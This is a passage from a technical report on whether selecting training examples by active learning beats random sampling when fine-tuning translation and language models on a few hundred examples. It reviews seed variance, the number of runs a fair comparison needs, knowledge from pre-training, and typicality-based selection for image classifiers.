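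Dodge and colleagues' results give clear evidence that some training orders are better than others on only one of their four datasets, which has 67,000 training examples. They report a significant difference between the best and worst orders on every dataset, but they chose those orders after seeing the results. If 25 orders are equally good and each has 25 runs, the best and worst will typically differ by about 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. The published p-values for order on the three smaller datasets are 0.003, 0.008 and 0.011, about what chance would produce.

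A more general explanation is that training magnifies any small change. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained image classifiers 100 times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 when only the order changed, and 0.26 when everything changed. Altering a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced roughly as much variation as the other sources. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. With five models for each condition, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the order did, and 0.0082 when both did.

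If fine-tuning a translation model is unstable in the same way, almost any change would have produced most of the variation that Flores and colleagues attribute to order, and there might be no good orders to find. Consistent with this, they found no strong evidence that the better orders ran from easy to hard or from short to long. But a pre-trained model fine-tuned on 100 sentences starts much closer to its final state than a network trained from scratch, so it may be less chaotic. A direct test would repeat each order several times with different dropout. If runs with the same order gave similar results, order would be a real cause of the variation.

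Their stopping rule may add to the variation. With 100 sentences in batches of eight, one pass through the training set takes 13 updates. Training could continue for up to 200 passes, but it ended after two passes without a better score on the held-out sentences. A small fluctuation in that score could make one run stop much earlier than another on the same data.

### When the choice of examples seems to matter more

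Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) seem to contradict the translation result in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model on seven text classification datasets, using 1,000 labelled texts at a time, a fifth of them for validation. To measure the effect of one factor, such as the order, they tried ten versions of it with everything else fixed and calculated the standard deviation of the results. They repeated this for 100 settings of the other factors and averaged the standard deviations. The choice of labelled texts affected the results more than their order did on all six datasets for which they give BERT's detailed results.

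The two findings are closer than they look. Training on a different set of texts changes the course of training just as a reshuffle does, so the effect that Pecher and colleagues measure for the choice of texts includes the same instability. On film review sentiment, the standard deviation was 0.93 points when the texts changed and 0.85 when the order did. As a rough correction, we can subtract the second variance from the first:

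$$0.93^2-0.85^2\approx 0.14$$

When all the factors varied together, the variance was 0.94, so the texts account for about 14 percent of it. The same calculation gives 4 to 14 percent on the three datasets with two classes and 28 to 36 percent on three datasets with more than two. The corrected shares for translation cover a similar range. This calculation assumes that new texts and a new order disturb training equally, which nobody has checked for these models.

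The pre-trained model is another source of chance, and experiments like these hold it fixed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pre-trained the same network with seven seeds and then fine-tuned each version with fourteen. The pre-training seed accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the outcome. A further experiment combined the initial weights from each of ten pre-training seeds with the data orders from the other nine. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its weights did with other orders, or how well its order did with other weights. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 each come from one pre-training run, so a subset that suits one of them may not suit a version of the same model pre-trained with a different seed.

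### Luck on the test set

A run can also score well because the test set happens to contain few of the sentences it would get wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and scored each run on two halves of the test set. After full-length training, the best quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second. The runs got different images wrong but had nearly the same underlying accuracy.

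The test set for translation had only 253 sentences. Suppose that the ChrF score of each test sentence goes up or down independently from run to run, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average over 253 sentences would then have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{253}}\approx 0.63$$

This is about as much as the scores of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 varied in total. The 10 points are only an assumption, but if they are about right, the small test set could account for much of the noise. FLORES Plus has 1,012 sentences, and using them all would halve the noise from the test set without any new translations.

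Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between runs, though. Jordan found such differences when training was short and when the test data came from a different source than the training data, and both conditions apply to the translation experiment. The large version of BERT that Dodge and colleagues used also had real differences between runs, while the smaller version had few. How well a run's score on one test set predicts its score on another can depend heavily on the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how well image classifiers withstand small changes to their input. The scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.97 for handwritten digits but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars.

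### Do better subsets exist?

*Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker?* (Althammer, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) compared random sampling with uncertainty sampling, diversity sampling and a method that picks queries on which two models disagree. It tested them by fine-tuning three kinds of search model, which rank passages by relevance to a query. The main comparison used 5,000 to 50,000 training examples, more than the budgets considered here. None of the strategies was significantly better than random sampling, and a few were significantly worse.

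The strategies also often require more annotation work than random sampling. For each selected query, an annotator reads down the list of results until they find a relevant passage, so a query with poor results takes longer to label. With one of the models, the disagreement method needed about 730,000 judgements to match what random sampling achieved with 250,000.

Yet random subsets of the same size produced models of very different quality. Althammer and colleagues drew four subsets at each size and scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they ordered the top ten results. With 1,000 examples, one model scored 0.27 when trained on its worst subset and 0.46 when trained on its best, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that some subsets train especially good models but that current strategies can't find them.

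They trained only once on each subset, however, so we can't tell whether a good result came from the subset or from a lucky run. The significance test doesn't help, because it only shows that one finished model is better than another across the test queries, and that difference could be due to the seed. Retraining on the best and worst subsets with new seeds would have settled the question.

If the subset accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance, a new run on the same subset keeps, on average, only that share of its lead. The best subset in this example scored about 0.095 above the midpoint of the range. A new run on it would lead by about 0.012 on average if the share were 13 percent, as in several of the translation settings, and by about 0.042 if it were 44 percent. The share for search models is unknown and could be higher. When Althammer and colleagues started from models that others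 had already fine-tuned for search, the best and worst subsets no longer differed significantly.

### How many runs a fair comparison needs

Recent work with larger models has had the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their accuracy benchmark. They had spent weeks building new training sets to explain differences smaller than this 7.7-point gap.

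They also compared 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning with the same number chosen at random. Training on the selected set gave a score of 69.5, against 69.0 for the random set. They had predicted a lead of more than 2 points. Because scores vary so much between seeds, one run on each set can't rule out a gain of that size, so the result doesn't establish their claim that data selection does nothing.

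A confidence interval from a single run accounts only for the random choice of test items, not for variation between training runs. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry seemed to improve steadily as its training set grew, and the confidence interval for the gain at one step excluded zero. The improvement disappeared when the experiment was repeated with three new seeds.

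Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs each method needs. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5 percent level with 90 percent probability, when single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$,

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 21\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The next table applies this to a gain of one ChrF point with 100 sentences. Its $\sigma$ pools the standard deviations that Flores and colleagues published for random sampling and the six strategies, excluding the failed run.

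| Setting | Standard deviation of a run | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all three languages | 0.53 | 6 |
| Flan-T5, German | 0.76 | 13 |
| Flan-T5, Afrikaans | 1.94 | 80 |
| Flan-T5, Filipino | 7.18 | about 1,080 |

Three runs were too few in most of these settings. The average requirement of 6 runs for the two larger models is also a little low, because the formula slightly underestimates the number when it is small. Llama 3.1 on Afrikaans would need 12. Correcting for six strategies instead of one raises the average from 6 to 9, so 12 runs per method would be sensible. At roughly 10 GPU-hours per active learning run, the six strategies would take about 720 GPU-hours for one model and language. Detecting half a point, BALD's average lead with the two larger models, would take four times as many runs as detecting one point.

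Flan-T5's standard deviation of 7 points on Filipino suggests that some runs are failing, as BERT's did. Jordan cites earlier work that suggested stabilizing BERT by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and then training for longer at a lower rate. Trying this on Flan-T5 before comparing strategies would make more sense than adding runs.

Each random-sampling run should use a newly drawn subset as well as a new seed. Ten runs on a single subset would show how much the seed matters, but their average would still depend on whether that subset was unusually good or bad, and more runs on it wouldn't fix this. Because all six strategies are compared with the same random baseline, a fixed total number of runs gives the most precise comparisons if random sampling gets about $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4, times as many as each strategy. These extra runs also take the least compute, since random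 sampling doesn't need to score examples.

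## What a few hundred examples teach a pre-trained model

A model may learn so much in pre-training that the choice of fine-tuning examples hardly matters. On this explanation, the model learns from a few hundred translations which task to perform, but nearly all its vocabulary and grammar comes from pre-training. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It would explain the flat learning curves in the earlier experiments, where most of the gain often came within the first 20 labels.

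There is good evidence that a small number of examples can be enough. But in some of the same experiments, the choice of examples had large effects, so we can't assume that any small set will do.

### Thirty-two sentence pairs

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sets of 16 to 4,096 sentence pairs, and on all 74,623 they had. The pairs covered translation in both directions between English and five other languages, so a set of 32 had three or four pairs per direction. With those 32 pairs, the model translated about as well as three general-purpose chat models of the same size, or better. Training on 1,024 pairs instead of 32 raised its average score by 2 points out of 100 on COMET, a neural network trained to rate translations. The remaining 73,600 or so pairs added only half a point.

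The model could also translate in directions it had not trained on. After training on 1,024 German-to-English pairs, it translated into English from all the languages tested, with at least 98.6 percent of the score it reached after training on every direction. It can't have learned Czech or Japanese from German sentences, so it must have learned them in pre-training.

The wrong examples could still mislead the model. After training only on translation into English, it often repeated the English source sentence when asked to translate it into another language. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on English sentences paired with word-by-word German translations, it translated other language pairs word by word too, and rendered a Chinese sentence as "Avoid again happen this way." The model apparently learns general patterns from its examples very quickly, such as which language to write in and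 how literally to translate. A random sample of a reasonable pool will usually show the right patterns, but a selected set might not if the selection rule favours one odd kind of example.

Covering more translation directions helped when the training set was small, and the benefit levelled off as the set grew. This is some evidence that variety of tasks matters at small budgets, but it is little evidence about variety among sentences for one language pair. Each larger training set contained all the smaller ones, so the experiment also can't show whether a different 32 pairs would have worked as well.

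### One word in 253 translations

Flores and colleagues looked for the same pattern in individual words. They fine-tuned a model to translate English into Filipino, training it one sentence at a time on the same data in several shuffled orders, and tracked its translations of 1,012 test sentences after each update.

In one shuffle, the model trained on "A prayer for our beloved nation" at step 91. The translation contains *panalangin*, the Filipino word for prayer. A few updates later, the model was putting *panalangin* into its translations of sentences about a subtropical storm and a rugby match. After several passes through the data, it still used the word wrongly in 253 of the 1,012 test translations. In another shuffle, the model first saw *panalangin* at step 14 and never misused it in this way.

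The model also wrote correct Filipino words that were not in the training data, such as *gulang* (age). At least one such word appeared in 42.7 percent of the test translations in one shuffle, compared with 16.3 percent in another. Pre-training is the only plausible source for these words, so the order of the training sentences affected how much of its existing knowledge the model used. Some of the words it used from pre-training were wrong, such as *katanya*, which is Indonesian for "he said". An automatic count found Indonesian words in 319 test translations in one shuffle and 154 in another, though these counts are somewhat too high because the two languages share words.

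Meanwhile, the model often failed to use words it had trained on. In four of five shuffles, 72.1 percent of the test translations lacked at least one Filipino word that they should have had and that the training data contained. In the fifth shuffle, the figure was 85.1 percent. These numbers are less damning than they seem, because one missing word is enough to count against a whole sentence. Suppose that a test sentence needs ten words from the training data and the model produces each with a probability of 0.88. The chance that at least one is missing is then

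$$1-0.88^{10}\approx 0.72$$

The model may also have used a correct synonym in some of these cases.

Flores and colleagues suggest that selection fails because models don't reliably learn the words in the selected sentences. They present this as a hypothesis because their case study covers one language and a batch size of one, where the model updates on each sentence separately. They don't name the model, but it could barely write Filipino at that stage. Its translation of the storm sentence includes "named na na na named". Llama 3.1, which scores about 64 ChrF on Filipino after 100 sentences, may make this kind of mistake much less often.

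### Why a new word leaks

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found similar leaks in larger models and with batches of eight. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and trained a model on each text separately, alongside ordinary data. One text claims that joy is most often associated with the color vermilion. After training on that text, the model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

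They measured the leak by comparing the probability of the keyword $w$ before and after training, averaged over unrelated contexts $c$ on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(w\mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(w\mid c)}\right]$$

For example, if the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of polluted water is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that context contributes a ratio of 100.

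The size of the leak depended on how surprising the keyword had been in its original text. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 leaked, while more predictable ones hardly did. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and it appeared after the model had seen a text only three times, 20 batches apart. Sun and colleagues then rewrote the 48 texts that leaked most to make the keyword less surprising. The median leak fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by half in the other two models, which is good evidence that surprise causes some of the leak.

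This could explain part of the harm from selecting unusual sentences. DelFy and uncertainty sampling could both easily collect translations full of improbable words, which the model would then use in the wrong places. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens more with selected sentences than with random ones.

*Panalangin* isn't a perfect match either. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the keywords leaked mostly into contexts on the same theme, so a color appeared where another color belonged, but *panalangin* replaced words that had nothing to do with prayer. Perhaps a model with very few Filipino nouns uses a new one wherever it needs a noun.

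### Does shared vocabulary help?

If fine-tuning taught vocabulary directly, training sets that share more words with the test set should give better scores. Flores and colleagues tested this on the 100 random subsets from their correlation experiment. For each subset, they measured the percentage of the test set's words it covers and its Jaccard similarity to the test set, which is the number of words found in both sets divided by the number found in either.

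With 100 sentences, the test score correlated significantly with coverage (0.33) and similarity (0.37) only for Gemma 2 on Filipino. With 500 sentences, those correlations fell to 0.05 and 0.06, and the only significant correlation was between similarity and the test score for Gemma 2 on Afrikaans (0.29). Flores and colleagues conclude that a training set with more of the right words doesn't necessarily teach the model to use them.

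Averaged over the nine settings, the correlations are slightly positive: 0.06 for coverage and 0.07 for similarity at 100 sentences, and 0.08 and 0.09 at 500. If shared vocabulary had no effect and the settings were independent, these averages would have a standard error of about 0.03. BALD's correlations average about 0.01 at both budgets. So shared vocabulary may help a little. The true effect could be two or three times as large as these averages, because much of the variation in the scores comes from the random seed, which no measure of the subset can predict.

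### Facts the model does not know

It is hard to tell which parts of a translation example are new to the model, but questions about single facts are easier to sort. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2 each question with ten different prompts, and collected the most likely answer and 16 random answers for each prompt. They called a fact highly known if the most likely answer was correct for every prompt, maybe known if it was correct for only some prompts, and weakly known if it was never correct but some random answers were. They called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong.

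They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 facts at a time and tested it on different facts. The table gives its accuracy when they stopped training at the best point (usually after five to ten passes through the data) and when they continued for 50 passes.

| Facts used for training | All test facts, stopped early | Highly known test facts, stopped early | All test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
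| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 98.0% | 41.8% |

A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still answered 95.6 percent of the highly known questions correctly. The model needed to learn to answer with a short name or place, and it could learn this even from facts it had never encountered.

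Models trained on the best and worst sets of facts still differed by six points. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style, since which examples are chosen affects how well the model uses what it already knows. But the natural mix, which random sampling would draw, scored within 0.1 points of the best category when they stopped training early. The mix contained enough maybe-known facts to provide nearly all of their benefit.

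An uncertainty score would also have trouble finding those facts. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct. Asked where Benedict is, it answered Louisiana or New Mexico, both wrong. Its answers to both questions were inconsistent, and only someone who already knew the correct answers could tell that the first question was worth training on and the second was not.

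The unknown facts did little harm at first because the model learned them slowly. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the accuracy after each pass, with $K$ and $U$ for the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model had learned so far and $D$ for the size of the training set:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{K}{D}-8.3\,\frac{U}{D}$$

If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of them would lower accuracy by 4.15 points. In the actual run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent as training continued. Stopping early avoids most of this loss. Flores and colleagues stopped early in their translation experiments, so the main harm from the hardest sentences may have been wasted labels rather than damage to the model.

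Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The models learned the question format in one or two passes. As they then learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points, but it didn't fall when the training data contained no unknown facts.

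They also trained only the attention layers, which move information between words. The model got 95 percent of the known training facts right but only 1 percent of the unknown ones, and its accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93 percent. So a model can learn a task while learning almost none of the new content in its examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

The damage occurred because the new names resembled old ones. Learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece made the model give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. When the new names were random strings of characters, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives a related interpretation of Sun and colleagues' result, that models may over-generalize what they have just learned.

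All these experiments on facts used far more than 500 examples. A short factual answer is either known or not, but a translation can contain one unfamiliar word among twenty familiar ones, so a translated sentence will rarely be as useless as an unknown fact.

### Preference training

Strong pre-training might also explain why selection fails when people compare outputs instead of writing them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In the online version, the current model writes the responses, and a separate judge model picks the better of each pair.

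The selection method first took the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs it rated furthest apart. The baseline drew pairs at random. Both used 10,000 training examples per dataset and three seeds per condition, with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The main score was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

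Random sampling had a higher average win rate than selection in 17 of 27 combinations of model, judge and dataset. In six of the ten that selection won, random sampling did badly because some runs collapsed, and the models lost more than 9 points on average on general benchmarks. In the other four, selection led by at most 2 percentage points. When a GPT-5 model was the judge, random sampling won all six comparisons. Selection took 181 seconds per training cycle, compared with 9 for random sampling.

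Oh and colleagues see preventing collapse in weaker models as one possible use for selection. In one collapse, Gemma 2B gave empty responses to all 16 prompts the researchers checked, yet its win rate was above 70 percent. On the harmlessness data, random sampling lowered this model's average score on the general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while selection kept it within half a point of its starting value. But the averages come from three runs, and their large spread suggests that one or two collapses account for most of the loss. With the second judge, selection also protected Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on the harmlessness data, but on a general instruction dataset the runs that used selection collapsed instead.

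Oh and colleagues attribute the overall result to strong pre-training and to the variety already present in the model's own responses. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also used at least 20 times as many examples as this report considers, and its labels were preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about translating a few hundred sentences.

### When there is little to draw out

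If selection fails because the model already learned most of what it needed in pre-training, the choice of sentences should matter much more in a language that pre-training barely covered. Such a language is therefore a better test. The Afrikaans results are useful here because three models with very different starting points used sentences from the same pool.

With random sampling, increasing the training set from 100 to 500 sentences raised Flan-T5's score from 7.3 to 28.4. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 started at about 58 and 68 and gained about one point or less. The choice of sentences also mattered more for Flan-T5. At 500 sentences, its best and worst strategies were 18 points apart, compared with 4 to 5 points for the other models. Both results fit the explanation.

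But the explanation doesn't predict that selection strategies would usually do worse than random sampling. Flan-T5 had so much left to learn that a good strategy had plenty of room to beat random sampling, yet only BALD did. Strong pre-training can therefore explain why selection makes so little difference with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but something else must explain the losses with Flan-T5.

One possible explanation is that a model that can't yet write Afrikaans can't usefully estimate which sentences are difficult for it. Its scores would then be least reliable where selection could help most. But this doesn't explain the results for core-set selection or BALD. Core-set selection uses the English sentences, which Flan-T5 processes well, and it still lost by 14 points. BALD did best, even though it depends on the model's own poor translations.

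Zhu and colleagues had less success when they trained Llama 2 on 1,024 sentence pairs for Icelandic and, separately, for Hausa, two languages that were nearly absent from its pre-training. The gains were modest. The model wrote words in the right language, but its translations often strayed far from the original meaning. Some of Flan-T5's 21-point gain may likewise come from writing text that merely looks like Afrikaans, since ChrF is based on matching character sequences. Afrikaans is also closely related to German, which Flan-T5 already translates fairly well, so the model may have started with more relevant knowledge than its first score suggests.

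These results also make flat learning curves harder to interpret. If a score barely rises between 100 and 500 sentences, the model may have already known the language, or a few hundred sentences may not be enough to teach it. Flan-T5 scored 31.2 on Filipino with both 100 and 500 sentences, which is far too low for a model that already knew the language.

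## Image classifiers with very few labels: typical examples first

Selection may also fail at small budgets because it uses the wrong criterion. Research on image classification suggests that when labels are few, it is better to label typical examples first, meaning those with many close neighbours in the pool, and leave uncertain and unusual ones for later. Theory and experiments both support this for images, but nobody seems to have tested it properly on text generation.

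### Two regions and a threshold

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, divide the data into two regions, one easier to learn than the other. A share $p$ of all examples lies in the easy region. Write $E(x)$ for the error there after $x$ labels. The error in the hard region follows the same curve more slowly, so that $m_2$ labels achieve only what $\alpha m_2$ would achieve in the easy region. The total error is then

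$$p\,E(m_1)+(1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

A random sample of $m$ examples puts about $pm$ labels in the easy region and $(1-p)m$ in the hard one. Suppose we move a few labels from the hard region to the easy one. The error falls in the easy region and rises in the hard one, and each change counts in proportion to the region's share of the data. The move lowers the total error if

$$p\,|E'(pm)|>\alpha(1-p)\,|E'(\alpha(1-p)m)|$$

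where $E'$ is the slope of the error curve. If the inequality points the other way, it is better to oversample the hard region.

In their example, $E(m)=e^{-m}$, $p=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.1$. The condition becomes $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}>0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$, which holds as long as

$$m<\frac{\ln 40}{0.78}\approx 4.7$$

The first label reduces the total error 40 times as fast in the easy region as in the hard one. But the easy region soon has little error left, and after about five labels, a label in the hard region reduces the total error more.

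The switch point of five labels depends entirely on how fast the error falls. If the error falls 100 times more slowly, so that $E(m)=e^{-0.01m}$, the switch comes at about 470 labels. So a budget of 300 labels can be small for one task and large for another. The next table gives the total error for this slower curve.

| Labels | Random sampling | Easy region only | Best possible split |
|---|---|---|---|
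| 100 | 55.6% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 300 | 26.1% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 500 | 19.6% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 20.0% | 12.4% |

With 100 labels, putting them all in the easy region gives an error about 6 points lower than random sampling. The gain is limited because a random sample already puts 80 of them there. Near the switch, random sampling is almost as good as the best possible split, so neither strategy would help on this task with about 500 labels.

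### What the model assumes

Hacohen and colleagues assume that the two regions are learned independently, so a label in one region doesn't improve the model in the other. That assumption fits translation poorly, because easy and hard sentences share grammar and common words. If labels in the easy region also help with the hard one, the case for starting there is stronger, but labels in the hard region can also help with the easy one, which weakens that case.

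They also assume that the error eventually falls to zero, but a constant error that training cannot remove would not change the slopes in the threshold test.

Their general proof that the preference switches assumes that the error falls faster than any power law, but real learning curves often follow power laws. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites translation experiments with exponents between 0.35 and 0.48. The preference can also switch when the error follows a power law. With $E(m)=(1+m)^{-0.4}$ and the same $p$ and $\alpha$, it switches at about 25 labels instead of 4.7.

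A bigger problem for language models is that the theory starts from an untrained learner. Suppose pre-training has already brought a model as far as 500 random labels would have. In the slower example, the model would already be past the switch, so the hard region would be the better choice from the start. If so, Llama 3.1 should gain most from hard sentences. Flores and colleagues found that easier sentences made better training data, so either the models were still in the early stage or the two-region picture leaves out something important about translation.

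### TypiClust

To use this theory, a program has to find the easy region without labels. Uncertainty is a poor guide when the model has seen only a few examples, so Hacohen and colleagues use typicality instead. They justify this with a simple classifier that labels a new point correctly if it lies close to a labelled one and otherwise guesses among $k$ classes. If each labelled point $x_i$ accounts for a small region of volume $v$ around it, and these regions don't overlap much, the error is about

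$$\frac{k-1}{k}\Big(1-v\sum_i f(x_i)\Big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the density of the data at $x_i$. The best points to label are therefore in dense regions, but far enough apart that they don't account for the same neighbours twice.

Their method, TypiClust, works in three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images, without any labels, so that similar images get similar internal vectors.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labelled examples after the round.
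3. Starting with the largest clusters that contain no labels, pick the most typical image in each.

The typicality of an image is one divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. This is essentially the inverse of the outlier score that Perlitz and colleagues used. An isolated image could still form its own cluster, so TypiClust ignores clusters with fewer than five images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

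Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. In the supervised experiments, the network trained only on the labelled images, with 10 or 50 new labels added in each of five rounds. Their plots show that TypiClust beat random sampling by a large margin, while the uncertainty methods and core-set selection did about as well as random sampling or worse. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) later found that TypiClust beat random sampling on CIFAR-10 by an average of 3.7 points when few labels were available, again with supervised training.

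In semi-supervised training, the network also learns from the unlabelled images. Trained this way with ten labels chosen by TypiClust, it reached 93.2 percent accuracy, which Hacohen and colleagues report as a 39.4 percent improvement over random selection.

Some of this gain probably comes from covering the classes. Ten random images from ten equally common classes include, on average, only

$$10\,(1-0.9^{10})\approx 6.5$$

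of the classes, and a network can't learn the name of a class for which it has no label. TypiClust's selections were better balanced. But it also beat random samples with the same number of images from each class, so balance can't be the only reason. Translation has no classes to miss, and this part of the advantage has no clear equivalent there.

Further experiments showed that TypiClust needs both typicality and diversity. Picking a random image from each cluster did worse than picking the most typical one. Picking typical images without clustering also did worse, because the most typical images in a pool tend to be nearly identical.

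Hacohen and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty sampling fails only because a model with few labels estimates its uncertainty badly. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 with its labels and used that network's uncertainty to choose examples for a new one. The new network did even worse than with ordinary uncertainty sampling. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that ordinary uncertainty sampling does less badly because its scores are so inaccurate with few labels that its selection is closer to random. Perlitz and colleagues' Oracle also performed poorly on most text generation tasks.

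### Why hard examples mislead a learner with little data

The two-region theory assumes that some data is easier to learn. Two other lines of work explain why examples near the boundary between classes can be bad to learn from, even when every label is correct.

Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, study logistic regression with far fewer labels than input dimensions. One direction in the input determines the class, and the others are irrelevant. Uncertainty sampling picks examples close to the boundary, so they differ very little in the direction that matters but a great deal in the irrelevant ones. With few examples, the classifier can separate the classes using those accidental differences.

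A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, each following a standard normal distribution, and the class depends only on the sign of the first. The learner has 100 labelled examples. It flips the sign of every example from the negative class and uses the average of the 100 vectors as its guess at the direction that matters, which is close to what logistic regression does with so few examples. The irrelevant part of this average has a length of about

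$$\sqrt{\frac{999}{100}}\approx 3.16$$

however the examples were chosen. The useful part is their average distance from the boundary. If the angle between the guess and the true direction is $\theta$ degrees, the error is $\theta/180$.

| Examples chosen from the pool | Useful part | Irrelevant part | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 3.16 | 42% |
| Farthest tenth from the boundary | 2.06 | 3.16 | 32% |
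| Nearest tenth to the boundary | 0.06 | 3.16 | 49% |

Training on the examples nearest the boundary gives an error barely better than guessing here, even though all of their labels are correct and the learner used the true boundary to choose them.

Țifrea and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression. Random sampling gives a lower error than sampling near the true boundary when there are far fewer labels than dimensions, the sampling method chose most of the labelled examples, and enough of the pool lies near the boundary. A better uncertainty score would therefore not fix the problem. In their experiments on 15 datasets with more than 100 features each, random sampling usually beat uncertainty sampling across a wide range of small budgets, and sampling near the best available boundary did even worse.

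Removing the quarter or half of the examples nearest the boundary improved uncertainty sampling a lot, but finding those examples required a classifier trained on every label. Avoiding examples near the current model's boundary, which requires no extra labels, did not help. Neither did mixing in some random examples, at least for many of the budgets. Core-set selection did better than uncertainty sampling but was still often worse than random sampling.

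Sorscher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while studying how to discard part of a labelled dataset. In their theory, a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) learns from examples labelled by another perceptron. Examples farther from the boundary again count as easier. When the original dataset is small compared with the number of parameters, keeping the hardest examples is worse than keeping a random set, and keeping the easiest is better. When the dataset is large, the order reverses.

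Their explanation is that easy examples provide coarse information about the boundary and hard ones provide fine detail. A learner with no estimate of the boundary needs the coarse information first. Once it has an estimate of the boundary's approximate direction, examples close to the boundary become more useful. In Dasgupta's example of repeated halving, which has only one dimension, the coarse stage ends almost immediately.

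They found the same reversal when they trained a neural network on parts of CIFAR-10. This is evidence that the result isn't limited to perceptrons, but it doesn't test active learning, because they used the labels to measure difficulty. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that using difficulty scores to discard data generally works badly once 30 percent or less remains. Choosing 100 to 500 sentences from a pool of 10,000 keeps only 1 to 5 percent.

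Pre-training again seems to make hard examples more useful. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned an image model pre-trained on a very large dataset, and it did at least as well with a tenth of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. That tenth is still 5,000 images, so the result doesn't show what would happen with 500.

We also don't know how many dimensions matter when fine-tuning a language model. Gemma 2 has far more parameters than there are words in 500 sentences, which looks like the situation Țifrea and colleagues describe. But the model already translates reasonably well, so fine-tuning doesn't have to find the right direction from scratch. Țifrea and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to neural networks.

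### One method for every budget

If the best strategy depends on whether the labeling budget is small, people need to know whether theirs counts as small before they choose. One earlier method determines this by repeatedly retraining the model and checking it on held-out labels, but Bae and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they tried to reproduce it. Their own method, Uncertainty Herding, makes the decision unnecessary by shifting gradually from selecting typical examples to selecting uncertain ones.

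It gives a labelled set $S$ the score

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}U(x_n)\,\max_{x'\in S}\,e^{-\lVert x_n-x'\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool, $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x_n$, and the distance is between the examples' internal vectors. The exponential is 1 for an example in the labelled set and close to 0 for one far from every label. The method repeatedly adds whichever example raises the score most, so it prefers examples with many uncertain neighbours that have no label nearby.

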